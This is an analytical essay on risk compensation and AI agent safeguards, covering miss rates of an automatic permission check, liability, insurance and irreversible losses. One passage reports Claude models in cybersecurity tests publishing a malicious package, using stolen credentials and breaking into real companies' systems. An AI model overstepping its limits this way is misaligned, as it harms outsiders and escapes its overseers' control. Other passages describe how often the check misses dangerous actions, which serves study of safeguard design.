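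Other official figures suggest that the caps worked. According to CDC's *Childhood Poisonings* (1985), emergency-room visits for products required to have the caps fell from 5.7 per 1,000 young children in 1973 to 3.4 in 1978. Visits for other products rose only from 1.8 to 1.9. Even if careless parents caused all of that rise, it would offset less than a twentieth of the fall. Whether the rule did more harm than good therefore depends mainly on whether the caps caused the fall, and Viscusi's aspirin result implies that poisonings would have fallen anyway.

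Child safety was also improving for other reasons. Glied (1999), in *The Value of Reductions in Child Injury Mortality in the U.S.*, found that accidental deaths among children declined sharply from the 1970s in almost every category. Deaths of child pedestrians fell about as steeply as deaths from poisoning, and safer bottle caps can't explain that. She found limited evidence that regulation of behavior had mattered and much more evidence that parents knew more about safety. Hilton (1992), in *Risk and Value Judgments*, adds that children's aspirin lost much of its market, partly because of its link to Reye's syndrome, and that more children were in day care. But poisoning deaths fell by about 6% a year between 1959 and 1972 and by about 13% a year over the next eight years, so something sped up the decline around the time of the rule.

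Viscusi reports that capped bottles accounted for a larger share of aspirin poisonings than of aspirin sales, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The law let manufacturers sell one size of each product without the cap, labeled for households without young children. Families with toddlers presumably bought more of the capped bottles, so those bottles would be involved in a disproportionate share of poisonings even if no parent had become less careful.

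It is also unclear how much of the carelessness came from false beliefs. Some parents left the caps off because they were a nuisance, which they could do without overestimating the protection the caps gave. Viscusi's follow-up, *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, lists such behavior among the causes and says that the rule's exact contribution cannot be separated from that of other changes in behavior.

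Still, it is easy to imagine adults overestimating the caps' protection. Under the official test, a package could pass even if 15% of the children opened it within five minutes, or 20% within ten minutes after a demonstration. Hilton thought that adults who did not know this might take too little care, and that calling the law "poison prevention" made the problem worse. The forensic review *Paediatric poisoning fatalities* describes the caps as a way to delay a child until an adult can step in. A parent who thinks of the cap as a barrier might leave a child alone with the package to answer the phone.

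Viscusi thought it unlikely that fully rational parents would respond so strongly. In his later model of how much care people take, a safeguard can increase total risk only if people overestimate it or strong assumptions hold. This reasoning is plausible for parents, who gain only a little convenience from leaving pills within reach, but it works less well for AI agents. The example firm's losses nearly tripled even when it knew the exact odds, because it took on a whole class of valuable work. A large increase in harm is therefore poor evidence that an agent's users misunderstood their safeguard.

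### One check, several miss rates

Even a user who has read the published figures may misjudge a safeguard, because its protection can vary from task to task. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to places it shouldn't go. Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number", but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

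A few weeks later, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent stress test, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for work on software infrastructure in which the user's goal was clear but the request left open exactly what the agent should act on, how far the effects could spread or how risky the work was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared the check's decision on each with the correct answer. The check missed 81% of the dangerous actions (uncertainty range 74% to 87%). It also blocked 32% of the harmless actions it reviewed, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's ordinary traffic, so the misses were not simply due to the check being lenient overall.

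| Test of auto mode's check | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data (March) | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks, after improvements (August) | 7% |
| Commands planted in paid testers' sessions (August) | 11% |
| Real cases inside Anthropic (March) | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests (April) | 81% |

These results are compatible, as Ji and colleagues say of their own figure and Anthropic's. Anthropic's 52 cases came from its employees' everyday work and were included because an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. Ji and colleagues deliberately made every request unclear, and such requests are much rarer in practice. Whether an action is acceptable depends on what the user agreed to, which is harder for a check to determine when the request is vague. Blatant attacks are among the easiest cases because hardly any user would have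 agreed to them. Anthropic therefore warns against taking the 7% as the rate for real work. It has also improved the check since the spring, so the 81% may be out of date.

A miss rate measured on routine work may not hold for the tasks that users add, because developers test and tune a check mostly on work that people already delegate. The new tasks may also come with vaguer instructions. When staff at JetBrains described work they did only because they had an agent, over a third mentioned unfamiliar areas, where it is hard to specify what the agent may access or change.

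Suppose the firm's safeguard were as good as auto mode's check and could in principle stop any of the agent's mistakes on the database. With a miss rate of 17%, the chance of a loss on a database task would fall from 6% to about 1%, and the 200 tasks would add about $15,900 a month to net benefit. With a miss rate of 81%, the chance would fall only to about 4.9%, and the tasks would add about $560 a month. With the highest miss rate in Ji and colleagues' range, the tasks would reduce net benefit by almost $1,000 a month.

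The firm would also delegate the wrong tasks. Relying on the 17% miss rate, it would delegate any database task worth more than about $20. If the true miss rate were 81%, it would lose an average of $47 on each task worth $50. The firm would be delegating these tasks because the safeguard had worked well on easier ones, even though it doesn't make them safe enough to be worth delegating.

Anthropic takes this into account when it advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and the example firm's database tasks probably involve such changes. But the advice comes near the end of the long August announcement, which opens by saying that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. A user who reads only the opening could easily conclude that the check is better than a person at everything.

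### Evidence of an informed choice

Using a safeguard does not show that someone understands it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, which means many of its users never chose it. Experience with agents doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs about them either. In METR's early 2025 experiment, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

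Users know the odds well enough if the correct figure wouldn't change their decision. In the example, this is true when the firm's estimate and the true chance of a loss are on the same side of 5%. A firm that puts the chance at 1% when it is 4% delegates the same 200 tasks as it would if it knew the truth.

The most direct test is to ask users what losses they expect. Before a firm starts delegating database tasks, a researcher could ask whoever makes that decision how many of every 100 tasks will end in a loss, and how much each loss will cost. A few months later, the researcher could compare the answers with the firm's logs. The questions should cover each type of task separately, because a firm might be too pessimistic about routine work and too optimistic about the database, and these errors could cancel out in an average.

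Viscusi and Cavallo (1994), in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, also measured beliefs, in a field test of child-resistant cigarette lighters with 200 people. They recorded how dangerous people thought the lighters were and what precautions they would take. People believed the new lighters were safer, but there was no clear evidence that they overestimated the improvement. Viscusi and Cavallo estimated how much the change in beliefs would reduce precautions, and still expected a net gain in safety. The bottle-cap studies inferred beliefs from poisonings instead of measuring them directly.

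Asking users has limits, because they may give a researcher a careful answer and then delegate out of habit. A better test would be an experiment in which a developer tells some randomly chosen firms how often its check misses dangerous actions on their type of work. If these firms read and believe the figure but keep delegating the same tasks as the others, ignorance was probably not the reason they delegated them. If they stop delegating 50 database tasks a month, those 50 were probably mistakes. If they add tasks, they had been underestimating the safeguard.

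Existing logs could provide weaker evidence. Informed users should delegate more where the check is reliable and keep reviewing actions where it is not, as the engineer at Gusto does when he works on production systems. Users' reactions to losses are also evidence. A firm that correctly expects six losses a month on its database tasks has no reason to change course after a month with six. If it takes the tasks back from the agent after the second loss, it probably expected fewer.

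## Subtracting the harm that falls on other people

A firm that knows its odds exactly can still leave other people worse off. If it delegates a database task with an expected loss of $60, we can infer that the task is worth at least $60 to the firm. We can't infer anything about the customer whose order disappears, because the firm didn't ask the customer and may not pay for the loss. The argument that a well-informed user cannot lose from a free safeguard therefore applies only to the person who chooses the risk. An evaluator has to subtract the harm to everyone else, called external harm, separately.

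Whether a harm counts as external depends on who chose to delegate. If an office worker delegates a job to save an hour and the agent deletes a mailing list, it is the employer who loses the list. The example has treated the firm as a single person, which is reasonable if managers decide what staff may delegate, but less so if each employee decides alone. An employer can at least set rules and restrict access, and customers can take their business elsewhere if they find out what happened. The owners of connected systems, such as a delivery company whose software receives the firm's orders, may have agreed to let the agent in without knowing what it would do there, and strangers have not agreed to anything.

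### Agents in strangers' systems

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, not ordinary delegation. Each model was instructed to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its products.

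In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package, but it obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data.

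These companies had not delegated anything to the models. When Anthropic published its first account in July, it had reached two of the three organizations involved, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A count of complaints would have missed both, so harm to outsiders is easy to undercount.

The incidents are weak evidence of how often this happens in everyday work. The July review found six such runs among 141,006, and Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic also found that auto mode's check would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. But an open internet connection can be intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after the testers had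 deliberately given it access. Many agents also have internet access in ordinary use.

### How large an external loss cancels the gain

Suppose each harmful event on a database task costs people outside the firm E dollars, on top of the $2,000 it costs the firm. Routine tasks harm no outsiders. With the safeguard, the 200 database tasks cause six harmful events a month, so outsiders lose 6E dollars a month.

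The database tasks bring the firm $8,000 a month after its own losses. They stop providing a net benefit overall when the harm to other people, 6E, reaches $8,000, which happens when E is about $1,333. The whole safeguard brings the firm $10,500 a month because it also saves $2,500 on routine tasks. Counting the harm to other people, it is worse than no safeguard once E exceeds $1,750.

| External loss per event (E) | Firm's gain from the safeguard | Outsiders' loss | Gain for everyone together | Gain if the firm had kept to routine tasks |
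|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,500 | $0 | $10,500 | $2,500 |
| $500 | $10,500 | $3,000 | $7,500 | $2,500 |
| $1,333 | $10,500 | $8,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $1,750 | $10,500 | $10,500 | $0 | $2,500 |
| $3,000 | $10,500 | $18,000 | −$7,500 | $2,500 |

The firm's gain is the same in every row. If it pays nothing toward E, it will delegate all 200 tasks whether an error costs a customer $5 or $5,000. When E is between $1,333 and $1,750, the safeguard is better than none, but adding a ban on delegating database work would be better still.

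The total can also be positive when some people lose. At an E of $500, the total gain is $7,500, but outsiders are $3,000 a month worse off. The firm could compensate them in full and still keep $7,500, but a positive total doesn't ensure that it will. Adding up dollars also can't settle the moral question of whether a gain to the firm can justify an uncompensated loss to its customers.

The thresholds, like the firm's own losses, depend on what the firm did before. If employees used to do the database tasks by hand and got 2% of them wrong, outsiders were already suffering four harmful events a month, and delegation adds only two. With labor at $50 a task, the firm gains $6,000 by delegating, so the threshold for the new tasks rises to $3,000. If the agent was already doing the tasks with no checks, outsiders gain from the safeguard, which prevents six events a month.

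Outsiders may also benefit from the work. If each database task is worth $5 to the customer whose order it corrects, customers gain $1,000 a month, and the threshold rises from $1,333 to $1,500.

### A free improvement that leaves everyone worse off

The firm's customers suffer from its agent but don't endanger the firm in return. Harm can also run in both directions, as it does among drivers or among companies whose agents all change the same shared software. Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, model this as a game among many identical people. Each person's payoff is

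f(x, x̄, θ)

where x is the person's own care, x̄ is the average care of everyone else, and θ is the quality of the safety technology. A subscript shows which of the three is changing. So f₂ is what a little more care by others is worth to you, and f₃ is what slightly better technology is worth to you if nobody changes behavior. The term f₁₃ measures whether better technology makes your own care more or less worthwhile.

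Each person takes everyone else's behavior as given and adds care until a little more would not repay the effort, which means f₁ = 0. When the technology improves, that point moves, and care changes by

dx/dθ = −f₁₃ / (f₁₁ + f₁₂)

Hoy and Polborn assume that when others become more careful, each person's best response is to raise their own care by less than the others did. This assumption keeps the system stable and makes the denominator negative, so the change in care has the same sign as f₁₃. Seat belts make f₁₃ negative because they make crashes less harmful, which reduces the benefit of avoiding one.

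The effect of the improvement on each person's welfare is then

f₃ + f₂ × dx/dθ

The first term is the direct gain, and the second is the change in other people's care multiplied by what their care is worth to you. The change in your own care does not appear because, as with the firm's delegation, a small change from the best choice has almost no effect on the chooser's payoff.

Any one of three conditions guarantees that a free improvement makes people better off:

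- Other people's care benefits you, and the technology makes them more careful (f₂ > 0 and f₁₃ > 0).
- What other people do harms you, and the technology makes them do less of it (f₂ < 0 and f₁₃ < 0). Here x stands for a harmful activity instead of care.
- Nobody's behavior affects anybody else (f₂ = 0).

Otherwise the gain is smaller than f₃, and it turns into a loss when

f₃(f₁₁ + f₁₂) − f₂f₁₃ > 0

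In words, everyone loses if the fall in care, multiplied by what that care was worth to others, exceeds the direct gain.

Hoy and Polborn give a numerical example in which a better treatment reduces the harm of a disease from 10 to 9 lost years of healthy life. People can lower their chance of catching it by taking care, but taking care is burdensome.

| | Only your own care protects you | Your own care provides 30% of your protection |
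|---|---|---|
| Level of care | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| Chance of catching the disease | 20% → 30% | 10% → 13% |
| Expected loss | 2.00 → 2.70 | 1.00 → 1.17 |
| Cost of taking care | 5.00 → 4.05 | 0.45 → 0.36 |
| Total cost per person | 7.00 → 6.75 | 1.45 → 1.53 |

In the left column, the disease does 35% more damage than before, but everyone is better off because they save so much effort. In the right column, it does only 17% more damage, but everyone is worse off. There, each person relaxes slightly to save effort and ignores the extra danger to others, and the treatment is not good enough to make up for that danger.

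The offset fractions point the wrong way. They are 450% in the left column and 270% in the right, so people gain in the case with the larger offset. Hoy and Polborn conclude that the size of an offset is a poor guide to whether people gain or lose. In a third case, where your own care provides 98% of the protection, people gain slightly more than they would have if nobody had changed behavior. (The printed gain of 1.12 contains an arithmetic slip and should be about 0.93, but that still exceeds the 0.91 expected with unchanged behavior.)

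For agents, f₁₃ can be positive or negative, depending on the safeguard. If a check reads commands for the user, the user gains less from reading them too. A preview listing the records that a command would delete probably makes a minute of reading more worthwhile. Backups resemble seat belts, with the added problem that a firm's backup restores the firm's records but doesn't bring back a parcel sent to the wrong address.

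If people buy safety features themselves and nobody can observe how careful they are, Hoy and Polborn recommend taxing features that make people less careful and subsidizing those that make them more careful. *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety* (Hoy, Huang and colleagues, 2023) qualifies this advice for features that prevent accidents. Better brakes also protect people the car would have hit, so a subsidy is justified unless drivers become so careless that they cause more accidents than before.

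A tax on an agent's automatic check would be hard to defend. It makes sense only when nobody can observe how careful users are, and an agent's logs can record which commands a user reviewed and how long each review took. An employer or insurer could use those records to reward care directly.

### Gossner and Picard's deduction

Drivers can also harm one another without ever meeting. A driver who responds to a safer road by driving faster makes more insurance claims, and everybody's premiums pay for them. This is why Gossner and Picard deduct added insured losses from a safety measure's direct gain. The same deduction works for losses that outsiders pay:

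gain = direct gain with unchanged behavior − added losses paid by insurers or outsiders

For the firm, this gives $2,500 − 6E, which turns negative when E exceeds about $417, but the true threshold is $1,750. The rule is too strict here because it leaves out the $8,000 that the firm gains from its new tasks. That gain is negligible only when the improvement is small. The next table returns to the version of the example with database task values spread evenly from $60 to $120.

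| Cut in the chance of a loss | Harmful events added on database tasks | E at which the new tasks stop being worthwhile | E at which the safeguard does worse than none | The same threshold by Gossner and Picard's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | $1,000 | $1,417 | $417 |
| 5% | 1.14 | $53 | $272 | $219 |
| 0.5% | 0.12 | $5 | $214 | $209 |

As the improvement gets smaller, the rule gets closer to the right answer, and the new tasks become much harder to justify. With a 0.5% cut, they are a net loss if each harmful event costs outsiders more than $5.

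Insurance can also change what a firm delegates before it has any safeguard. If an insurer paid half of every loss and charged a premium that didn't depend on the firm's behavior, the firm's own expected loss on a database task would be $60 instead of $120. It would then delegate all 200 tasks, each worth $100, even without a safeguard. The insurer and, eventually, its other customers would bear the other $60 per task.

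### Care per task and number of tasks

The distinction between harm per task and total harm also appears in law. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separates the care people take in an activity from how much of it they do, such as how attentively someone drives each mile from how many miles they drive. Expected accident losses are the amount of activity multiplied by the loss per unit, and care affects only the loss per unit.

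Under a negligence rule, people who cause harm pay only if they took less care than the law requires. Careful drivers still hit some pedestrians but owe them nothing, so they have no reason to count that risk when deciding whether to go out, and may take the car "on a mere whim". Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, so a driver makes a trip only if it is worth more than the expected damages.

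Suppose courts required no care from the firm beyond installing the safeguard. Under negligence, the firm would install it, owe outsiders nothing and delegate all 200 database tasks at any value of E. Under strict liability, each of those tasks would cost the firm $60 plus 3% of E, so it would stop delegating them when E passed $1,333. That is also the point at which delegating them stops being worthwhile for the firm and outsiders combined. The firm would still keep the safeguard for routine work, so the safeguard could no longer do more harm than good.

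Courts could in theory include the amount of activity in the standard of care. Shavell thinks they don't because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive. A judge would find it just as hard to say that a firm should have delegated 140 database tasks instead of 200. A judge could more easily rule that letting an agent change a live database without human review is careless in itself, especially where the agent's developer advises against it. Courts could then treat part of the question of how much to delegate as a question of care.

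Customers who know the risk need less legal protection than strangers do. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, diners who know how risky each restaurant is will weigh the danger along with the price of a meal, and dirty restaurants will lose business. If diners know only the average risk, a restaurant can't charge more for having a cleaner kitchen, so without liability it has no reason to clean. If they underestimate the risk, they eat out too often unless strict liability makes restaurants include the harm in their prices. The firm's customers probably don't know whether an agent handles their orders, let alone how often it gets one wrong.

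Strict liability has a weakness when victims can also prevent harm. The delivery company could limit what the agent may change, or connect its system to fewer agents. If the firm pays for every accident, the delivery company has less reason to do either. Shavell proves that no rule based on losses and on each side's care can lead both sides to choose the right amount of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. He prefers strict liability when it matters more to limit the injurer's activity than the victim's. That condition fits cases where the victims are strangers, since they are usually going about their normal lives.

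Courts apply strict liability to a few activities, such as keeping wild animals, but they generally require the activity to be both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. That requirement would fit AI agents badly, because as more firms delegated dangerous work to them, total harm would grow while the legal case for strict liability became weaker.

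### Making somebody pay for an agent's errors

Current law often leaves the loss with the victim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that contracts divide losses between an agent's provider and the business that deploys it, but give nothing to an injured person who never signed one. European Union member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt new product liability rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. That liability would not cover the customers in the example, who lose only money.

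A separate EU proposal on AI liability failed earlier. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) describes renewed calls for a liability law after recent incidents with AI agents, including harm during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the parliament's centrist groups disagree about it.

Negligence law is hard to apply to agents because liability depends on what harm a person could have foreseen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one instruction, and that a user can't foresee them all. According to the paper, the defense that a harm was unforeseeable is likely to weaken as the dangers become common knowledge. That defense would already be weak for the example firm, whose logs record about six database losses every month.

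Strict liability avoids the question of foresight, but it doesn't settle who should pay. *Acting with AI* (2026) finds it best suited to agents that work like simple tools and fail because of a defect. Where a person and an agent planned the work together over a long exchange, the paper recommends that courts examine who directed what. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would hold the provider responsible when an agent exceeds its authority, and the account holder responsible for malicious instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. That seems fair, but it wouldn't make the firm limit its database work, because the firm has only delegated more, without doing anything malicious or ignoring a warning.

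Even a well-designed rule works only as far as victims can enforce it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows that businesses check their agents' work too little when they bear only a fraction of the harm. If the firm ended up paying for a quarter of outsiders' losses, it would keep delegating database tasks until E reached $5,333, four times the right threshold. The firm may pay even less than a quarter if victims are as unaware as the two organizations that Anthropic contacted.

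Making the provider pay instead might change very little. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider that becomes liable raises its fees, and nobody's safety investment or profit changes. Higher prices can still be useful, because in Shavell's account they are how strict liability reduces activity. When taxi fares include the cost of accidents, people take fewer taxis. But the price has to rise most for the riskiest use, and a fee per token doesn't do that.

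Suppose E is $2,000 and the provider compensates outsiders for their $12,000 a month in losses. If it recovers the money by charging the firm $10 more for each of its 1,200 tasks, a database task still earns the firm $30. The firm therefore keeps delegating all 200 database tasks, although each is worth $100 and costs the firm and outsiders a combined $120.

Liability can also discourage firms too much. If customers gain $5 from each database task but the firm must pay for all their losses, it stops at an E of $1,333 when it should continue to $1,500. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises a related worry that if more care is expected from more capable agents, large developers might avoid building specialized ones. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) mentions a different remedy, in which courts take away profits a developer made unjustly at others' expense. Such profits may be much larger or smaller than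 the harm, so taking them would deter less precisely than making the developer pay for the damage.

### What insurers could add

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that private insurance is a more efficient answer to unexpected AI losses than liability without fault. This is a good argument about compensation, because an insured customer gets paid without having to prove who caused the loss. But if the customer's insurer pays instead of the firm, the firm still has no reason to delegate less.

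Insuring the firm against claims creates the opposite problem, because the firm may stop worrying about harm that its insurer will pay for. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers can sometimes more than offset this by charging each customer according to its risk, leaving it with part of every loss, monitoring what it does and refusing to cover reckless firms. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects the largest benefit for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders, because firms face little market penalty for those. He also acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged superficial compliance, and he thinks AI developers would need a carefully designed legal mandate.

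The form of the premium matters as much as its size. Suppose E is $2,000 again and an insurer covers the outsiders' losses. If the insurer charges the firm a flat $12,000 a month, another database task adds nothing to the bill, and the firm delegates all 200. If it charges $60 for each database task, the firm's cost per task rises to $120 and it delegates none. A discount for having the safeguard rewards care, much as a negligence rule does, but only a premium that rises with the number of risky tasks also limits activity. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) works on the measurements such a premium would require. It links both an agent's recorded behavior and the customer's exposure to the losses an insurer has to price.

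Most insurers are far from charging this way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from agents is covered by "silent coverage", older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers haven't priced that risk, so a firm with such a policy can delegate more without paying a higher premium. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

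Some insurers now exclude AI losses altogether, and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) identifies other risks that private insurance can't ordinarily cover. Past claims are a poor basis for setting prices when agents change every few months. Three companies also supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

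An exclusion can improve incentives by making the firm responsible for its own liabilities again, but only if the firm can pay. A company with $50,000 in assets loses the same amount whether its agent does $50,000 of damage to strangers or $5 million, so neither strict liability nor a lawsuit gives it extra reason to prevent the larger loss.

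## Treating losses that cannot be repaired

The gap between the damage an agent can do and what its company can pay matters most when no payment would help. A loss is irreversible when nobody can undo it or compensate for it. A backup can restore deleted orders, and money can compensate a customer for a lost parcel, but neither can bring back a dead patient or make a leaked secret private again. Some irreversible losses also end the activity that caused them, as when an agent deletes all of a firm's records, including the backups, and the firm has to close.

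The example firm could absorb every loss considered so far, because its database tasks bring in more than they lose. Now suppose that each database task, even with the safeguard, also carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of closing the firm for good. If the chance per task is q and the firm delegates n tasks, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − (1 − q)^n

At 200 tasks a month, the firm delegates 2,400 a year and faces about a 2.4% chance of closing each year, or 21% over ten years. Among a thousand such firms, about 24 would be expected to close each year. None of them faced this risk before the safeguard, because they did not delegate these tasks to the agent.

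After ten years, 79% of these firms would have had no event, so the database work would appear to them to be worth $8,000 a month with no offsetting loss. Such a record is weak evidence of safety. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 100,000, a firm would need about 300,000 tasks without an event, which would take 125 years. A thousand firms that pooled their records could reach that number of tasks in under seven weeks, though they would probably see an event in that time unless the true chance were well below 1 in 100,000.

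The formula assumes that events are independent, which is doubtful when many firms use the same model. Suppose instead that each year there is a 2.4% chance that a single defect closes all 1,000 firms at once. The average is still 24 closures a year, but about once every 42 years, 1,000 firms would close together. Customers who could have switched firms after 24 closures might then have nowhere to go.

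The earlier method still works if someone can put a price on the event. Each database task earns the firm $40 after ordinary losses, so if the chance of the event is 1 in 100,000 per task, the tasks stop being worthwhile when the event costs more than $4 million. A firm worth $1 million that counts only its own loss sees an expected cost of $10 per task and keeps delegating. If the event also costs other people $9 million, the full expected cost is $100 per task, which exceeds the $40 earned. After ordinary external harm, the firm could at least compensate its victims, but this event destroys the firm, and no sum would be enough for some losses.

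### An actor who gains while survival falls

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell models a decision where the bad outcome is final. His main example is an AI lab that might cause an existential catastrophe, but the model applies to anyone who risks a disaster of fixed size for a gain that grows with use. Other people first do an amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which represents how capable it makes the system or how widely it deploys it. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S).

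The lab's utility is 0 after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise. One unit of C is whatever adds one unit of utility, and k is how much better life without the system is than the catastrophe. The lab therefore maximizes

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Pushing a little further raises the second factor and lowers the first. The derivative with respect to C is

e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]

which is zero when C + k = S. The best choice is thus C = S − k whenever S exceeds k. When it doesn't, the lab does best to leave C at 0, and survival is certain. Putting C = S − k back into the survival formula gives

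survival = e^(−(1 − k/S))

If k is 0, doubling the safety work leads the lab to push exactly twice as far, so S drops out and the probability of survival stays at e^(−1), or 37%, however much safety improves. If k is 1, safety work makes survival less likely.

| Safety work (S) | Lab's choice (C) | Survival | Lab's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
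| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1.89 |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 4.07 |

When S doubles from 2 to 4, each extra unit of C becomes half as dangerous. The lab raises C until the proportional gain from another unit, 1/(C + k), has also halved. This requires C + k to double from 2 to 4, so C triples from 1 to 3. If the lab had kept C at 1, survival would have risen to 78%. The offset fraction is about 178%.

More safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning that the lab considers life without the system worse than the catastrophe. Even then, the chance stays below 37%. That limit depends on the formula used for survival. If the formula were 1 − C²/S and k were 0, the chance would stay at two thirds regardless of how much safety work the lab does. Under both formulas, more safety work lets the lab raise C at the same risk.

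The lab's expected utility rises in every row of the table, for the same reason that a well-informed user cannot lose from a free safeguard. An evaluator who scored the safety work by the lab's own welfare would record a gain of more than half when S goes from 2 to 4. The same change lowers expected utility from 0.61 to 0.47 for someone who values survival at 1 and gets nothing from the system. Such a person would need to get at least 17% as much benefit from each unit of C as the lab does for the change to be worthwhile. The lab's choice is rational for the lab, but that does not make it good for people who share the catastrophe and not the gains. Since nobody could compensate them afterwards, an evaluator should report the chance of survival separately instead of including it in the lab's net benefit.

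### Ceilings, delays and restraint

The model assumes that the gains from C keep growing as C rises. If there were no gains beyond C = 3, then with k = 1, survival would still fall to 47% as S rises to 4. After that, the lab would have no reason to raise C further, so survival would recover to 69% at S = 8 and 90% at S = 30. Trammell expects this U shape to be typical.

The example firm's ordinary losses follow the same path. The first safeguard raised them from $5,000 to $14,500 a month because the firm had 200 tasks waiting. A second safeguard halving the risk again would cut them to $7,250, since the firm has no more tasks to add. The ceiling may also explain why studies find especially strong compensation in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. Going slightly faster can win a race, while airline passengers would gain very little from even the most reckless flying.

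A second limit is that people take time to respond to a safety improvement, and the risk is lower until they do. This is one reason Trammell thinks offsets are usually only partial. The delay also makes offsets easy to miss, because a researcher who sees no faster deployment a month after publishing a safety paper has learned almost nothing about the long run. When a loss would be irreversible, a few safer years are valuable even if the risk later returns, particularly if people use them to find better protection.

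The model also assumes that safety concerns are holding the lab well below the level it would otherwise choose. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted this in 2024, seeing little "meaningful restraint" among developers. A developer already going at full speed cannot respond to better safety by speeding up, so safety work would reduce the risk. Trammell largely agreed about the systems of the time, which he considered neither very capable nor very dangerous, but he thought there was a good chance that this would change. The objection therefore depends on the period it describes. A developer that holds back a model because it seems unsafe has room to speed up, as the firm in the example did.

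The same commenter argued more convincingly that, in a world where everyone is restrained, the greatest danger comes from whichever developer most underestimates the risk and presses ahead. Much technical safety work helps developers form a shared understanding of the danger, which would make such an outlier less likely.

### The climber and the chalk

Trammell's lab does more harm because it responds to safety. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures can make the eventual disaster worse even if nobody responds to them. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher without preventing the fall, so it would be irresponsible to hand it over. Their argument about AI has four premises:

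- A safety failure will occur, by which they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
- We shouldn't do things that we expect to make the world worse.

How much this matters depends on how fast the possible damage grows. Suppose it doubles every year, and a safety measure cuts the yearly chance of failure from 80% to 60%. The expected damage at the first failure then rises from 1.3 times the first-year level to 3 times. If the damage grows by 10% a year, the same measure raises that figure only from about 1.03 to 1.07, and an extra year or two of useful AI could easily outweigh the added damage.

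Optimists reject the first premise, because safety might improve faster than danger grows. By the cumulative formula, a constant 2.4% chance of failure each year makes failure almost certain in the long run, but if the chance halves every year, the total chance of failure is only about 5%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people who write code, set rules and shut off power, which limits how reliable it can get. They add that control becomes harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas damage requires no precision, and that if AI's power to protect only matches its power to harm, chance fluctuations will sooner or later favor harm. If the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level and the activity never stops, failure is certain, but that level could be one in a million, which would make the average wait a million years.

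Other critics accept that failure will come and try to make it less damaging, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, and they concede that handles on the rock face could be a great idea because the climber could grab them while falling. But they doubt that such measures can keep up with a very powerful AI, because reversing damage is harder than causing it and nobody can reverse a death. The distinction between delaying a failure and limiting its damage is still useful for the example firm. An automatic check resembles the chalk, because it postpones the first disaster while the firm gives the agent more and more access. A backup stored where the agent cannot reach it resembles the net, because it limits the damage when the agent fails.

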